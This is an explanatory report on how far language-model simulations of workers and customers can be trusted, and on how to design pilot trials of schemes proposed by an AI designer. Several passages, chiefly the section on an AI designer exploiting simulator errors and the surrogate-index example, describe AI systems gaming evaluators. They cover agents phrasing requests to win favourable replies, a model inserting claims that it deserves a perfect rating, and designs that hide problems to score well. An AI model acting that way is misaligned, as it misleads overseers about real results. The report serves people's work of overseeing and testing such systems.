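Simulated participants are language models prompted or trained to answer as people would. The simplest method is to give the model a persona, such as a 34-year-old with two children and six years on the night shift, and ask what this person would do under the new scheme. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes more elaborate methods. In one, a research team interviewed 1,000 people in depth and gave a model each person's transcript. The simulated people matched the real people's answers on a large American social survey 85% as accurately as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later.

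Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on records of what people did. The virtual players in DeepMind's investment game also learned from records, but those records came from people playing that same game. Prompted models are often too agreeable, and fine-tuning can reduce this. *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports that simulated users take up offers and engage with content more often than real users, and rarely reject things silently, as people commonly do. If the support centre asked simulated workers whether they would join a voluntary mentoring scheme, too many would probably say yes.

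The overseer might ask whether the bonus would raise or lower the number of problems solved, which of ten bonus schemes would work best, how large the gain would be, or how much workers' responses would vary. A simulation can correctly predict the direction of an effect or the ranking of designs but still be wrong about how large the effect is or how much it varies between people.

### Evidence on directions and rankings

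Auctions are a good test of simulated people because economists have run decades of experiments on how real people bid. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five language models bid in seven auction settings. In a second-price auction, like the one for Ana and Ben's Friday off, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so people do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so she must decide how far below that value to bid. The table shows the average distance from the theoretically best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. The researchers reconstructed the human figures from published summaries.

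| Bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, like people, did much worse in the first-price auction. When five auction formats were compared in pairs, GPT-4o matched people on which format was harder in eight of the ten pairs. But in second-price auctions, most people who misbid bid too much, while 81% of GPT-4o's misbids were too low, so a forecast of the seller's revenue based on GPT-4o's bids could have been badly wrong.

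GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before each bid, bid almost perfectly, so its bids did not show which auction people find harder. Llama-3-8B, a small model, got the order of difficulty backwards. A more capable model is therefore not always a better stand-in for a person, and the overseer should test any model on cases where she already knows what people did.

Shah and colleagues also tested a change to the instructions for a second-price auction. People bid more honestly when the instructions describe the auction as a rising clock and each bid as the price at which the bidder drops out. This wording reduced errors for GPT-4o and Claude but raised them for Gemini, from 5.0% to 9.3%. The researchers recommend trusting a ranking only when several models agree on it.

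Workers talk to one another, so the overseer would also want to know whether simulated groups behave like real ones. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in foreign-policy experiments with 771 human groups, some of which decided as equals while others advised a leader. The researchers replaced each participant with a GPT-4o agent that had a persona. In one experiment, the instructions described the options for fighting an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The experimental change moved human and simulated groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons, and in four of the six the results also agreed on whether the effect was statistically significant.

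The simulation did not help predict who would respond most. In the experiments with individuals, the researchers examined 108 possible links between a personal trait and the strength of the response. Six were significant among people and eleven in the simulation, but no link was significant in both.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, used tasks closer to the support centre's. They gave 11 language models the instructions from nine operations management experiments, on decisions such as how much stock to order. Qwen-72B reproduced the hypothesis-test results of seven experiments, and a much smaller model from the same family reproduced those of three. Experiments in which several people interacted were harder to reproduce. In one, customers could judge a product partly by its queue, because a long queue suggests that well-informed customers are buying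 and no queue suggests that they aren't. None of the 11 models reproduced both inferences.

### Effects of the wrong size and too little variation

Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. Suppose 20 of the AI designer's 100 schemes would help in practice. A simulator with these rates would approve 16 of the 20, but also 66 of the other 80. An approved scheme would be no more likely to help than one picked at random. The overseer would learn more from a ranking of the schemes than from a list of those the simulator approved.

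The effects of combined changes are even harder to predict. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interaction effects, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. An example of an interaction would be the ticket bonus doing more harm once the team leaders have gone.

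Even a close match with human results can be weak evidence that a simulator works. GPT-4's forecasts for 70 American survey experiments had a correlation of 0.81 with the real effects. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed 156 comparisons from these experiments and found that GPT-4 came close enough to the human effect to pass a standard test in 58 of them. But always forecasting no effect would have passed 42 of the same 58, because many of the human effects were small. GPT-4 passed the other 16 where a forecast of zero failed, compared with the one or two expected from a simulator that ignored the treatment, so its forecasts contained real information, though much less than 58 passes would suggest.

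Shao and colleagues reduced the error in GPT-4's forecasts by multiplying them by a factor estimated from the other experiments. The original forecasts had 10% less squared error than a forecast of zero, and the corrected ones had 66% less. But the right factor may change with the model. The same researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on experiments that told people how many others wanted action on climate change. Real people's beliefs about what others thought moved by 0.351 standard deviations, and simulated people's by 0.065. Earlier models had tended to exaggerate effects, but this one produced less than a fifth of the real change.

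Simulated people also tend to resemble one another too closely. Zhang and colleagues found that real participants' stock orders varied widely while the models' orders clustered around a few values. In four of the nine experiments, a difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the mismatch between people and one of the better models. Queues are shorter when every ticket takes the same time, so simulated workers who all worked at the same pace could make the leaner routing look much better than it is. A simulation with too little variation could also miss a small group of workers who would abuse the bonus.

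### Realistic answers, wrong effects

A company can't compare simulated and real responses to a scheme it hasn't introduced. It can check whether simulated workers resemble its real workers today, but this is a poor test of how well the simulation predicts a change. Suppose workers solve 8.0 problems an hour now and would solve 8.2 with a bonus. One simulator predicts 8.0 without the bonus and 9.0 with it, and another predicts 6.0 and 6.2. The first simulator is closer to the real rate in both cases, but it predicts a gain five times too large, while the second gets the gain exactly right.

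Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that language models can predict individuals' responses fairly well and still misjudge the effects of an intervention. They used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small language models simulated each participant's beliefs, support for climate policies and effort in a task that led to tree planting. On 100-point scales, the models' errors about individuals averaged 24 to 26 points, almost as good as the 23 to 24 points of two regressions fitted to human data. But they misjudged the effects of the messages and exercises by about 9 points, roughly twice as much as the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between errors about individuals and errors about effects was only 0.10.

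The researchers then tried to improve the prompts using only data from people who had seen no message, much as a company would have to. Showing the models answers from similar people made the simulated individuals more realistic in all three models, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt had the models reason from a person's values to their behaviour. It improved eight of the nine estimates, but a test of realism would not reliably have selected it.

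This is partly because the models linked attitudes and behaviour too closely. Among people, the correlation between believing in climate change and working to plant trees was 0.11, but in the basic simulation it was 0.39. A simulation of the support centre might likewise overstate how often workers who approve of careful service keep providing it when the bonus rewards speed. Li and Ji studied only climate experiments and did not test the largest models, so the errors may be smaller on other topics or with larger models. But their result gives the overseer good reason not to assume that a realistic simulation is accurate.

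### Correcting a simulation with a few real people

Hullman and colleagues describe two ways to combine simulations with human evidence. In the first, *simulate-then-validate*, researchers use simulated participants to choose which designs to test, then test them on people and base their conclusions on the human results. The second, statistical calibration, combines both kinds of data in one estimate. For an average outcome, a common version is

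estimate = Ȳ − λ(f̄ₙ − f̄_N).

Ȳ is the average result for the n people in a real test, f̄ₙ is the simulator's average prediction for those same people, and f̄_N is its average prediction for a larger group of N others. The weight λ, usually between 0 and 1, determines how much the simulator's predictions affect the estimate.

Suppose 50 workers chosen at random try the bonus and solve an average of 7.0 problems an hour. The simulator had predicted 8.0 for them and 8.6 for the other 950. With λ at 1, the estimate is 7.0 − (8.0 − 8.6) = 7.6. This is the same as subtracting the simulator's error of 1.0 for the tested workers from its prediction of 8.6 for the rest. With λ at 0.25, the estimate is 7.15, and with λ at 0, it is the human average of 7.0. Analysts choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise. To estimate the effect of the bonus, they would make the same kind of estimate for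 workers without it and subtract that from the estimate for workers with it.

This correction works even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as the human sample represents the people the company cares about. Its benefit depends on the correlation ρ between predictions and real outcomes. With a large simulated sample and the best λ, n people give about as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) people would without simulation. The 50 workers are then equivalent to 57 if ρ is 0.35 and to 98 if ρ is 0.7.

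So far the gains have been small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues review, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 more human decisions. Zhu and colleagues found almost no gain. With human results for a quarter of the participants, the average error was 0.086 using the human data alone and 0.085 with the best estimated λ. Setting λ to 1, which trusts the simulator fully, raised the error to 0.100. When they deliberately used unrepresentative human samples, adding the simulation reduced the error in only 41% of trials and increased it on average. A company with enough volunteers to measure the simulator's bias may therefore learn nearly as much from the volunteers alone.

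### Designs unlike anything in the training data

Models may do well on famous experiments partly because they remember them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized one of the climate experiments in all 20 of Shao and colleagues' checks. Hullman and colleagues mention a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared models with people on new scenarios. That study is encouraging. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study's forecasts were just as good for unpublished experiments, with a correlation of 0.90. But those experiments were surveys, which are much more alike than the schemes an AI designer might invent.

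A simulator that fits existing records perfectly can fail when the rules change. *General Social Agents* (2025) demonstrates this with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other also gets a large bonus. The researchers mixed agents with instructions such as "always pick 17" until their choices matched those of real players exactly. When the rules changed, people chose differently, but these agents kept picking the same numbers.

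A simulation can also leave out what people would need to misbehave. Sreedhar and colleagues simulated a class in which a teacher tried out different penalties for late work. The simulated students cheated under strict penalties only after they were given a private room to talk in. If a simulation of the support centre has no break room, it might never show the night shift agreeing to slow down. The more unusual the AI designer's scheme, the harder it is to know what else the simulation is missing.

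### An AI designer that exploits the simulator's errors

Testing many designs on a simulator also tends to make the best-scoring design look better than it is, even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose none of the AI designer's schemes would change output, and the simulator's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5%. The best of ten schemes will appear to raise output by about 8%, and the best of 1,000 by about 16%. The overseer should know how many schemes the AI designer tried and discount the best score accordingly.

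An AI designer that learns from a simulator's scores can systematically find the kinds of design that the simulator overrates. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), researchers trained AI agents to help users played by a language model. When this simulator gave nearly the same response each time, the agents' scores with it stayed high throughout training, but their performance with users played by a different language model rose and then fell. The agents had learned to phrase requests in ways that got favourable replies from the first model. Training with a more varied simulator largely prevented this.

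Something similar can happen when researchers train the simulator itself. *OdysSim* (2026) describes training a model to imitate people, with other language models as judges. The model learned to raise its score by inserting statements that the relationship between the speakers deserved a perfect rating. It also learned to give short, bland answers, which gave the judges fewer mistakes to find.

Simulated customers would make the support centre's schemes look better than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers volunteer their order numbers, stay polite and put up with errors. AI service agents succeeded with 63.6% of real people but up to 77.8% of simulated ones. An AI designer that optimized routing for such customers might cut the time allowed for working out what an angry caller wants, and the simulation would show no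 harm.

Optimizing against a simulator can still work if the simulator has learned from real decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write hints that help people recognize AI-written text. Their simulator learned from about 21,000 decisions by real people who had seen similar hints. It picked the more helpful of two hints only 64% of the time. Even so, new participants who saw the optimized hints were right 63.8% of the time, at least 8 percentage points more often than with the alternatives. One alternative used the same method but replaced the 21,000 human decisions with decisions simulated by the language model being trained.

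That comparison illustrates the risk of using one model family as both AI designer and simulator. If a model wrongly predicts that workers will stay conscientious under a ticket bonus, it may propose the bonus and then simulate conscientious workers who confirm the prediction. This can happen even if the designer doesn't deliberately search for errors in the simulator. A simulator from another family would help, particularly if the AI designer never saw its scores. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a similar precaution, using different AI judges for training and testing. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share some mistakes, so using a different simulator doesn't replace a test with people.

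### Screening designs before people test them

The evidence supports using simulated participants for screening, to choose which designs to test with people. Shah and colleagues' auction simulations with GPT-4o cost less than $400, compared with about $15,000 for a similar human study, so the support centre could afford to compare dozens of schemes. It would first check that the simulators correctly rank a few changes it has made before. It could then test on real workers the schemes that several models rank highly, and one or two that they rank poorly, to find out whether the models are ranking good schemes too low.

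Simulations can also help people think through a plan. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency team, simulating evacuations of a graduation ceremony with up to 13,000 agents. The team used the simulations to improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures, not as forecasts. Its members began to trust the simulations after checking simple scenarios against reality, and even flawed early versions prompted them to explain things they knew but had never written down. The support centre's team leaders could likewise watch a simulated week and point out what would never happen.

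The evidence doesn't support approving a scheme because it did well in a simulation. Before approving the ticket bonus, the overseer would need to know how large its effects are and whether some workers would abuse it, and simulated workers don't reliably predict either. A bad result can be more useful than a good one. If a simulated worker earns more by closing tickets with useless replies, the overseer can confirm from the bonus formula that the trick works, without trusting the simulator. Real workers might still find a trick even if no simulated worker does.

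## Running a pilot when participants affect one another

A pilot is a limited trial of a design with real participants before wider use. When people share work, compare pay and copy one another, a design tried on some of them usually affects the rest. This is a problem for a pilot run like a drug trial, which gives the treatment to people chosen at random and compares them with everyone else. In the earlier example, comparing the 50 random workers who tried the ticket bonus with the other 950 works only if the bonus made no difference to the 950.

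### How a bonus changes the comparison group

Suppose the support centre's workers close 8 tickets an hour, and the company offers the bonus to a random half of each team. The workers offered it pick out the easy tickets and close 10 an hour. Their colleagues get the hard ones and close 6. The pilot shows a gain of 4 tickets an hour. But if everyone had the bonus, nobody could take more than an equal share of the easy tickets, so everyone would close 8 again and the company would be paying the bonus for no gain.

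This is interference, the case where one participant's treatment changes another participant's outcome. Let z be the full list of who has the bonus, with a 1 or a 0 for each of N workers, and let Yᵢ(z) be worker i's output under that list. Management wants to know the total effect:

average over all workers of Yᵢ(1, 1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0, …, 0)

In the example this is 8 − 8 = 0, but the pilot measured 10 − 6 = 4.

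Without interference, a worker's outcome depends only on her own entry in the list, so she has two possible outcomes. With interference, she can have as many as 2ᴺ, and *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2019) explains that nobody can estimate effects without restricting these possibilities. A common restriction is that people affect one another only inside their own group. A worker without the bonus is then in one of two situations, depending on whether any of her teammates have it. In the example, she closes 6 tickets an hour if half her teammates have the bonus and 8 if none do, and only the second figure is a fair comparison.

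Besides sharing work, participants can affect one another by comparing pay. For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018) paid some groups of Indian manufacturing workers equally for a month and others according to their earlier productivity. Where workers couldn't easily see how productive their colleagues were, unequal pay lowered output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. A pilot that gives the bonus to every second desk also creates unequal pay, and any resentment this causes might disappear once everyone has the bonus.

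Randomizing individuals works better for tools that people use alone. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial in 66 large firms that gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to a random half of 7,137 workers. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. The median worker had only one close colleague with the tool, so the trial provides little evidence about departments where everyone has it. Some workers in the comparison group also got licences, which reduces the measured effect of assigning one.

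### Randomizing whole teams

Cluster randomization assigns whole groups to the new design or the old one. If teams don't affect one another, it estimates the difference between a team in which everyone has the bonus and a team in which nobody does. They would affect one another if all 40 of the support centre's teams took tickets from one queue, because the bonus teams could still pick out the easy ones. The company would have to give each team its own random share of the tickets during the pilot. Teams can also affect one another through people who work in two of them. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* (Kim, Schauer and Ciolino, 2025) describes hospital trials that counted such staff with the site where they worked most, or left them out.

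The method suits team bonuses and also rules that a whole group must share, such as a rota. Its cost is lost precision. People in the same team have the same leader and similar customers, so the twenty-fifth member adds less information than the first. The intra-cluster correlation, or ICC, measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. For groups of m people, the trial needs more participants by a factor called the design effect:

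design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

For 40 teams of 25 with an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, so 1,000 workers provide about as much information as 455 independent ones. Suppose the standard deviation of output between workers is 2 tickets an hour. With 20 teams in each half, the pilot has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.53 tickets an hour, compared with 0.35 if the workers were independent. It would miss a gain of 0.3 tickets an hour nearly two times in three.

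The table shows what happens if the company randomizes larger groups and the ICC stays the same.

| Groups | People in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 teams | 25 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 10 floors | 100 | 5.95 | 168 |
| 4 departments | 250 | 13.45 | 74 |

A group of any size is worth at most 1/ICC people, which is 20 here, so four departments are worth at most 80 people even if the company hires thousands more. The ICC is a guess until someone calculates it from past records. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites, and at 0.10 the 40 teams would be worth only 294 people.

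A company with four departments also has too few of them to rule out chance. There are only six ways to choose two departments out of four, so even if the bonus did nothing, the two that received it would be the best two one time in six. No result from this draw alone can meet the usual 5% limit on false alarms. With 40 teams there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20, so the company should randomize teams within departments if it can. If only whole departments can adopt the change, a pilot can still reveal serious failures, but it can't measure the average effect with any confidence.

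Even with 40 teams, chance may put most of the night shift in one half. Kim and colleagues avoided such an imbalance in a trial with 44 emergency physicians. They generated 10,000 random divisions, discarded those whose groups differed too much in things like experience, and picked one of the rest at random.

### Introducing a design in stages

In a stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually gets the new design, in random order. The support centre might move ten teams to the new routing each quarter. Analysts compare the teams that have switched with those still waiting, and usually compare each team with its own past. They have to separate the effect of the routing from other changes over the year, and they assume the waiting teams carry on as before.

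Most analyses also assume that a design has its full effect immediately. Suppose the new routing lowers a team's output by 4% in its first quarter, while people learn it, then raises output by 2% in the second quarter and 6% from the third. In the first quarter of the rollout, comparing switched teams with waiting teams shows a loss of 4%. In the second, half of the switched teams are new to the routing, so the comparison shows a loss of 1%. In the third, it shows a gain of 1.3%. By the fourth, no teams are waiting. The three comparisons average a loss of 1.2%, although the routing eventually raises output by 6%.

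*Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) proves that the standard estimate can have the opposite sign from the true effect, however much data the trial collects. It recommends estimating the effect separately for each length of exposure, which requires more data. A company with four departments may not have enough data for any analysis. In simulations with very few groups, *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods* found that no common method both avoided bias and kept false alarms to 5%.

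A stepped wedge suits changes that a company would introduce gradually anyway and can't easily withdraw, such as a new workflow that requires training. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls the design valid in that case, but says there is no ethical justification for making some groups wait just to measure a benefit that nobody doubts. Proposal (c), removing team leaders, might suit this design because a reporting structure can't change every day. But team leaders who know they will lose their posts next quarter may stop coaching or leave. The waiting teams would then perform worse, which would make the removal look better than it was.

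### Switching a rule on and off

A switchback experiment treats the whole organization as one unit and turns a rule on or off at random for each successive block of time. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a taxi platform testing a new pricing rule. If only some drivers had the new prices, their behaviour would change what the other drivers earned, so the platform switches the whole city. The experiment estimates the total effect, which is the difference between having the rule on all the time and off all the time.

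A switchback experiment works only if the effect of one block fades soon after the next begins and people don't change their behaviour in anticipation of the next block. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a platform that charges either $2 or $2.20 a mile in each of 20 blocks of 1,000 ride requests. Drivers' locations at the start of a block still reflect the previous fare. If this lasts for 200 requests, the analyst can discard the first 200 in each block and keep the remaining 16,000 requests. But the platform randomized the fare only once per block, so the experiment has 20 independent assignments rather than one for each request.

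Discarding the data collected just after each switch is usually worthwhile. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) studies systems in which the effects of past conditions fade quickly. In these systems, halving the error takes an experiment about eight times as long with a standard design, but only a little over four times as long when data from a well-chosen period after each switch is discarded.

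Switchbacks therefore suit rules that software applies immediately and whose effects fade within hours. The new routing might qualify if the queues empty every night. If they don't, day-long blocks would be far too short, because the slower desk in the earlier queueing example took hundreds of working hours to approach its long-run average wait.

The ticket bonus is poorly suited to a trial that switches it on and off. Workers who knew it would return on Monday could hold Friday's finished tickets until then, which would make the bonus appear to raise output. Keeping the schedule secret would help, but some workers might still hold tickets back in the hope of a bonus the next day. A rule can also change people's behaviour permanently. The fine at the Haifa day-care centres doubled lateness, but if the centres had switched it on and off each week, lateness might have been equally high in weeks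 with and without the fine, and the comparison would have shown no effect.

### A trial of management practices in India

The best-known randomized test of a new way of running factories is a trial of consulting advice at textile firms near Mumbai. Human consultants wrote the advice, so the trial is evidence about AI designers only by analogy. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) reports that the consultants recommended 38 standard practices, such as recording quality defects by type, servicing machines regularly and linking pay to performance. The researchers randomly chose 11 of the 17 firms to receive a month of diagnosis and four months of intensive help. The other six received only the diagnosis and the recommendations.

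No firm had plants in both groups. This precaution was sensible because owners in the first group copied the new practices to their other plants, where adoption rose by 17.5 percentage points without any consulting. If those plants had been the comparison group, the practices would have looked less effective than they were.

In the published version of the study, Bloom and colleagues found that productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with the other firms. Output rose by about 9%, and J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that defects fell by roughly half. The sample of 17 firms was small, but there are 12,376 ways to choose 11 of them, the effects were large, and the researchers had about 100 weeks of data for each plant.

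In 2017 the researchers returned with the same consulting company. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, compared the share of the 38 practices in use:

| Plants in the trial | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Diagnosis only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The plants that received intensive help had lost 40% of their gain, less than the researchers and consultants had predicted. The researchers estimated that output per worker was still 35% higher than at the comparison firms, though they inferred this from looms per employee because they couldn't afford to collect output data again.

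Plants that had adopted preventive maintenance, systematic defect records or a system for disposing of old stock mostly kept them. They more often dropped written procedures posted on the wall and daily meetings about defects. In the plants that received intensive help, the arrival of a new plant manager accounted for more than half of the dropped practices. This suggests a risk in proposal (c), since the team leaders may be the people who keep other changes going.

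### What can make a pilot look better than the design

People may work differently because somebody is studying them. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s. In the Indian trial, consultants visited and measured both groups, and nobody told the comparison firms that they were a comparison group, so attention alone is unlikely to explain the result. The support centre could hold the same meetings and collect the same data in every team, whether or not the team gets the bonus.

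People use a new tool less once the novelty wears off. In the Copilot trial, 55% of workers with a licence used it when they first received it, but weekly use later settled at around 37%. A two-week pilot would have recorded mostly the early enthusiasm. A longer pilot helps, though some effects take longer to appear than any practical pilot can last.

Pilot teams also tend to get more help than later teams will. The Indian plants in the first group received an average of 733 hours of consulting, and the others received 225. The recommendations alone raised adoption by 12 percentage points, about a third of the increase with intensive help. An AI designer's proposal is also a set of written recommendations. If the company sends its best trainers to the pilot teams and emails the document to everyone else, the pilot will overstate the effect of the document alone.

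A sponsor who wants the pilot to succeed may also bias it. In India, the consulting company collected the data on its own work, so a member of the research team visited the firms about every two months to check the figures with the directors. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms for the Copilot trial, and this may have attracted firms already keen on the product. At the support centre, neither the manager who championed the bonus nor the AI designer should choose the pilot teams or analyse the results.

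### Deciding in advance what would count as success

A sponsor who looks at enough numbers can find good news in almost any pilot. If the bonus had no effect and the company tested 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Stopping the pilot at the first good week causes the same problem.

Pre-registration means recording the main outcome and the planned analysis before the trial starts, preferably in a public registry. Researchers pre-registered *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment on AI and teamwork with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, so large companies can work this way. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* describes a trial of working hours at 63 American medical training programmes, with patient deaths within 30 days as the main outcome. The researchers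 also surveyed trainees and measured their sleep, but they couldn't substitute better sleep for the main result if more patients died.

For the ticket bonus, the plan might read as follows:

- **Main outcome:** problems solved per hour, counting only those for which the customer doesn't write in again within 14 days.
- **Success:** after 12 weeks, the bonus teams solve at least 0.5 more problems an hour than the others, and the difference is statistically significant.
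- **Stopping early:** for two weeks in a row, the share of tickets that customers reopen is 5 percentage points higher in the bonus teams.

The plan can require less evidence to stop the pilot than to call it a success, because ending a harmless scheme by mistake usually does less harm than continuing a harmful one. It should also name someone other than the sponsor who can stop the pilot. If the pilot finds no significant increase in complaints, the overseer should check how large an increase it could have detected before concluding that the bonus is safe.

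### Whether employees have to agree

Patients in an ordinary medical trial can each decline to take part, but a worker whose whole team gets a new rota can avoid it only by changing teams or quitting. This lack of choice was the main issue in a trial that assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to standard limits on working hours or to flexible ones, which waived rules on maximum shift length and rest between shifts. The programme directors agreed to take part, but nobody asked the trainees. As Kim and colleagues recount, critics objected that the trial exposed trainees to more fatigue, with risks to them and their patients. The investigators replied that individual consent was impractical and the risk minimal. They also pointed to the trial's finding of no difference in outcomes for trainees or patients, which is reassuring but which nobody knew when the directors agreed.

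Researchers use the term "gatekeeper" for someone who gives permission on behalf of a group. Kim and colleagues note that gatekeepers may not share the group's preferences and often have power over its members. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* argues for limiting their authority, but accepts that a trial may sometimes go ahead when individual consent can't be obtained. Asking for individual consent can also bias the results. If workers already know which teams will get the bonus, those who expect to earn more may be more willing to join.

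*Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* is more permissive. It says that choosing the order at random poses little ethical difficulty if every site will get a programme anyway and they can't all get it at once. That seems right for a new routing system that management has already decided to introduce. That reasoning doesn't cover a pilot of the ticket bonus, because the pilot is meant to show whether to use the bonus at all, and some workers would bear the risks of a scheme that the company might then reject.

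An employer could reply that it is often allowed to change a bonus for all 1,000 workers without asking them, so trying the change on 500 first exposes fewer people to a mistake. This is a good argument for running pilots, but a weaker one for running them without consent, particularly when an AI designer can easily propose schemes that no manager would have risked introducing for everyone. The support centre could at least tell workers about the pilot and consult representatives they have chosen before assigning anyone at random. It could also guarantee that nobody earns less during the pilot than before, and promise not to use the pilot's data to discipline anyone.

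## Effects that arrive late or only at full scale

A properly randomized pilot measures effects only on the teams in it and only while it runs. The ticket bonus could pass every test in its 12-week plan and the company could still regret adopting it, because some effects take longer than 12 weeks to appear, some appear only once all 1,000 workers have the bonus, and the pilot teams may have responded better than the others will. A more precise estimate from the same teams over the same 12 weeks would not reveal any of these problems.

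### Predicting a result that is years away

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used to predict an outcome that nobody can observe yet. Cancer researchers, for instance, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. A single measurement rarely captures everything that matters later, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into one forecast.

Their method needs two sets of data. In the experiment, the analyst knows who got the new design and what their early outcomes were, but the long-run outcome Y hasn't happened yet. In a set of older records, she has both early and long-run outcomes, and doesn't need to know who was under which design. From the older records she estimates the surrogate index:

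μ(s, x) = the average Y among people with early outcomes s and background x

She then calculates μ for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the average μ for people with the new design minus the average μ for people without it.

This gives the right answer under three conditions. First, the experiment must assign people at random, or as good as at random after adjusting for their background. Second, the same early outcomes must lead to the same later outcomes in both sets of data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Third, the design must affect later outcomes only through the early outcomes in the index, which is called surrogacy. If two groups have the same early outcomes and background, but only one had the new design, their later outcomes must be the same on average.

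Athey and colleagues tried the method on a 1980s Californian job-training programme for people on welfare. An experiment in Riverside County assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the nine-year results aside and tried to predict them from Riverside's early results and the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

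| Early data used | Effect so far, in points | Surrogate index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 6 years | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so anyone who assumed that the effect seen in the first 18 months would continue would have overestimated it by more than 80%. The index was almost exactly right after 18 months but badly wrong after three, and an analyst who didn't already know the answer would have had trouble telling how long to wait.

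Because they had the nine-year results, the researchers could also test the conditions. Among people with similar records for the first three months, those in the programme later did 5.2 points better, so surrogacy failed. With 18 months of records, this difference fell to 0.4 points. Comparability failed a statistical test even then, although the estimate was good. Without the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data were consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Most of the apparent precision therefore came from assuming surrogacy, which a company can't test until it has the long-run results.

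### When the AI designer optimizes the early measures

Suppose the support centre wants more customers to renew their yearly contracts. In its old records, the renewal rate was 0.1 percentage points higher for each extra point of tickets closed on the same day, and 0.3 points higher for each point fewer reopened by customers. A pilot of better routing raises same-day closing by 10 points and cuts reopening by 2 points. The index predicts that the renewal rate will rise by 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 points.

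The company then asks an AI designer for the process that scores highest on the index. It proposes closing each ticket after one reply and making customers who are still stuck fill in a long new form. Same-day closing rises by 20 points and reopening falls by 5, so the index predicts a 3.5-point gain in renewals. But the scheme also drives customers away directly, which lowers renewals by, say, 6 points, for a true loss of 2.5. The surrogacy condition assumes that this direct effect is zero. Searching for the highest index score does not rule out designs with such effects, and may favour them, because hiding a problem is often easier than solving it.

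This is Goodhart's law applied to a forecast. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that learned from informative advertisements that clicks lead to purchases, then used clicks to judge clickbait. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, describes a platform that finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, then sends everyone a notification every 7 days.

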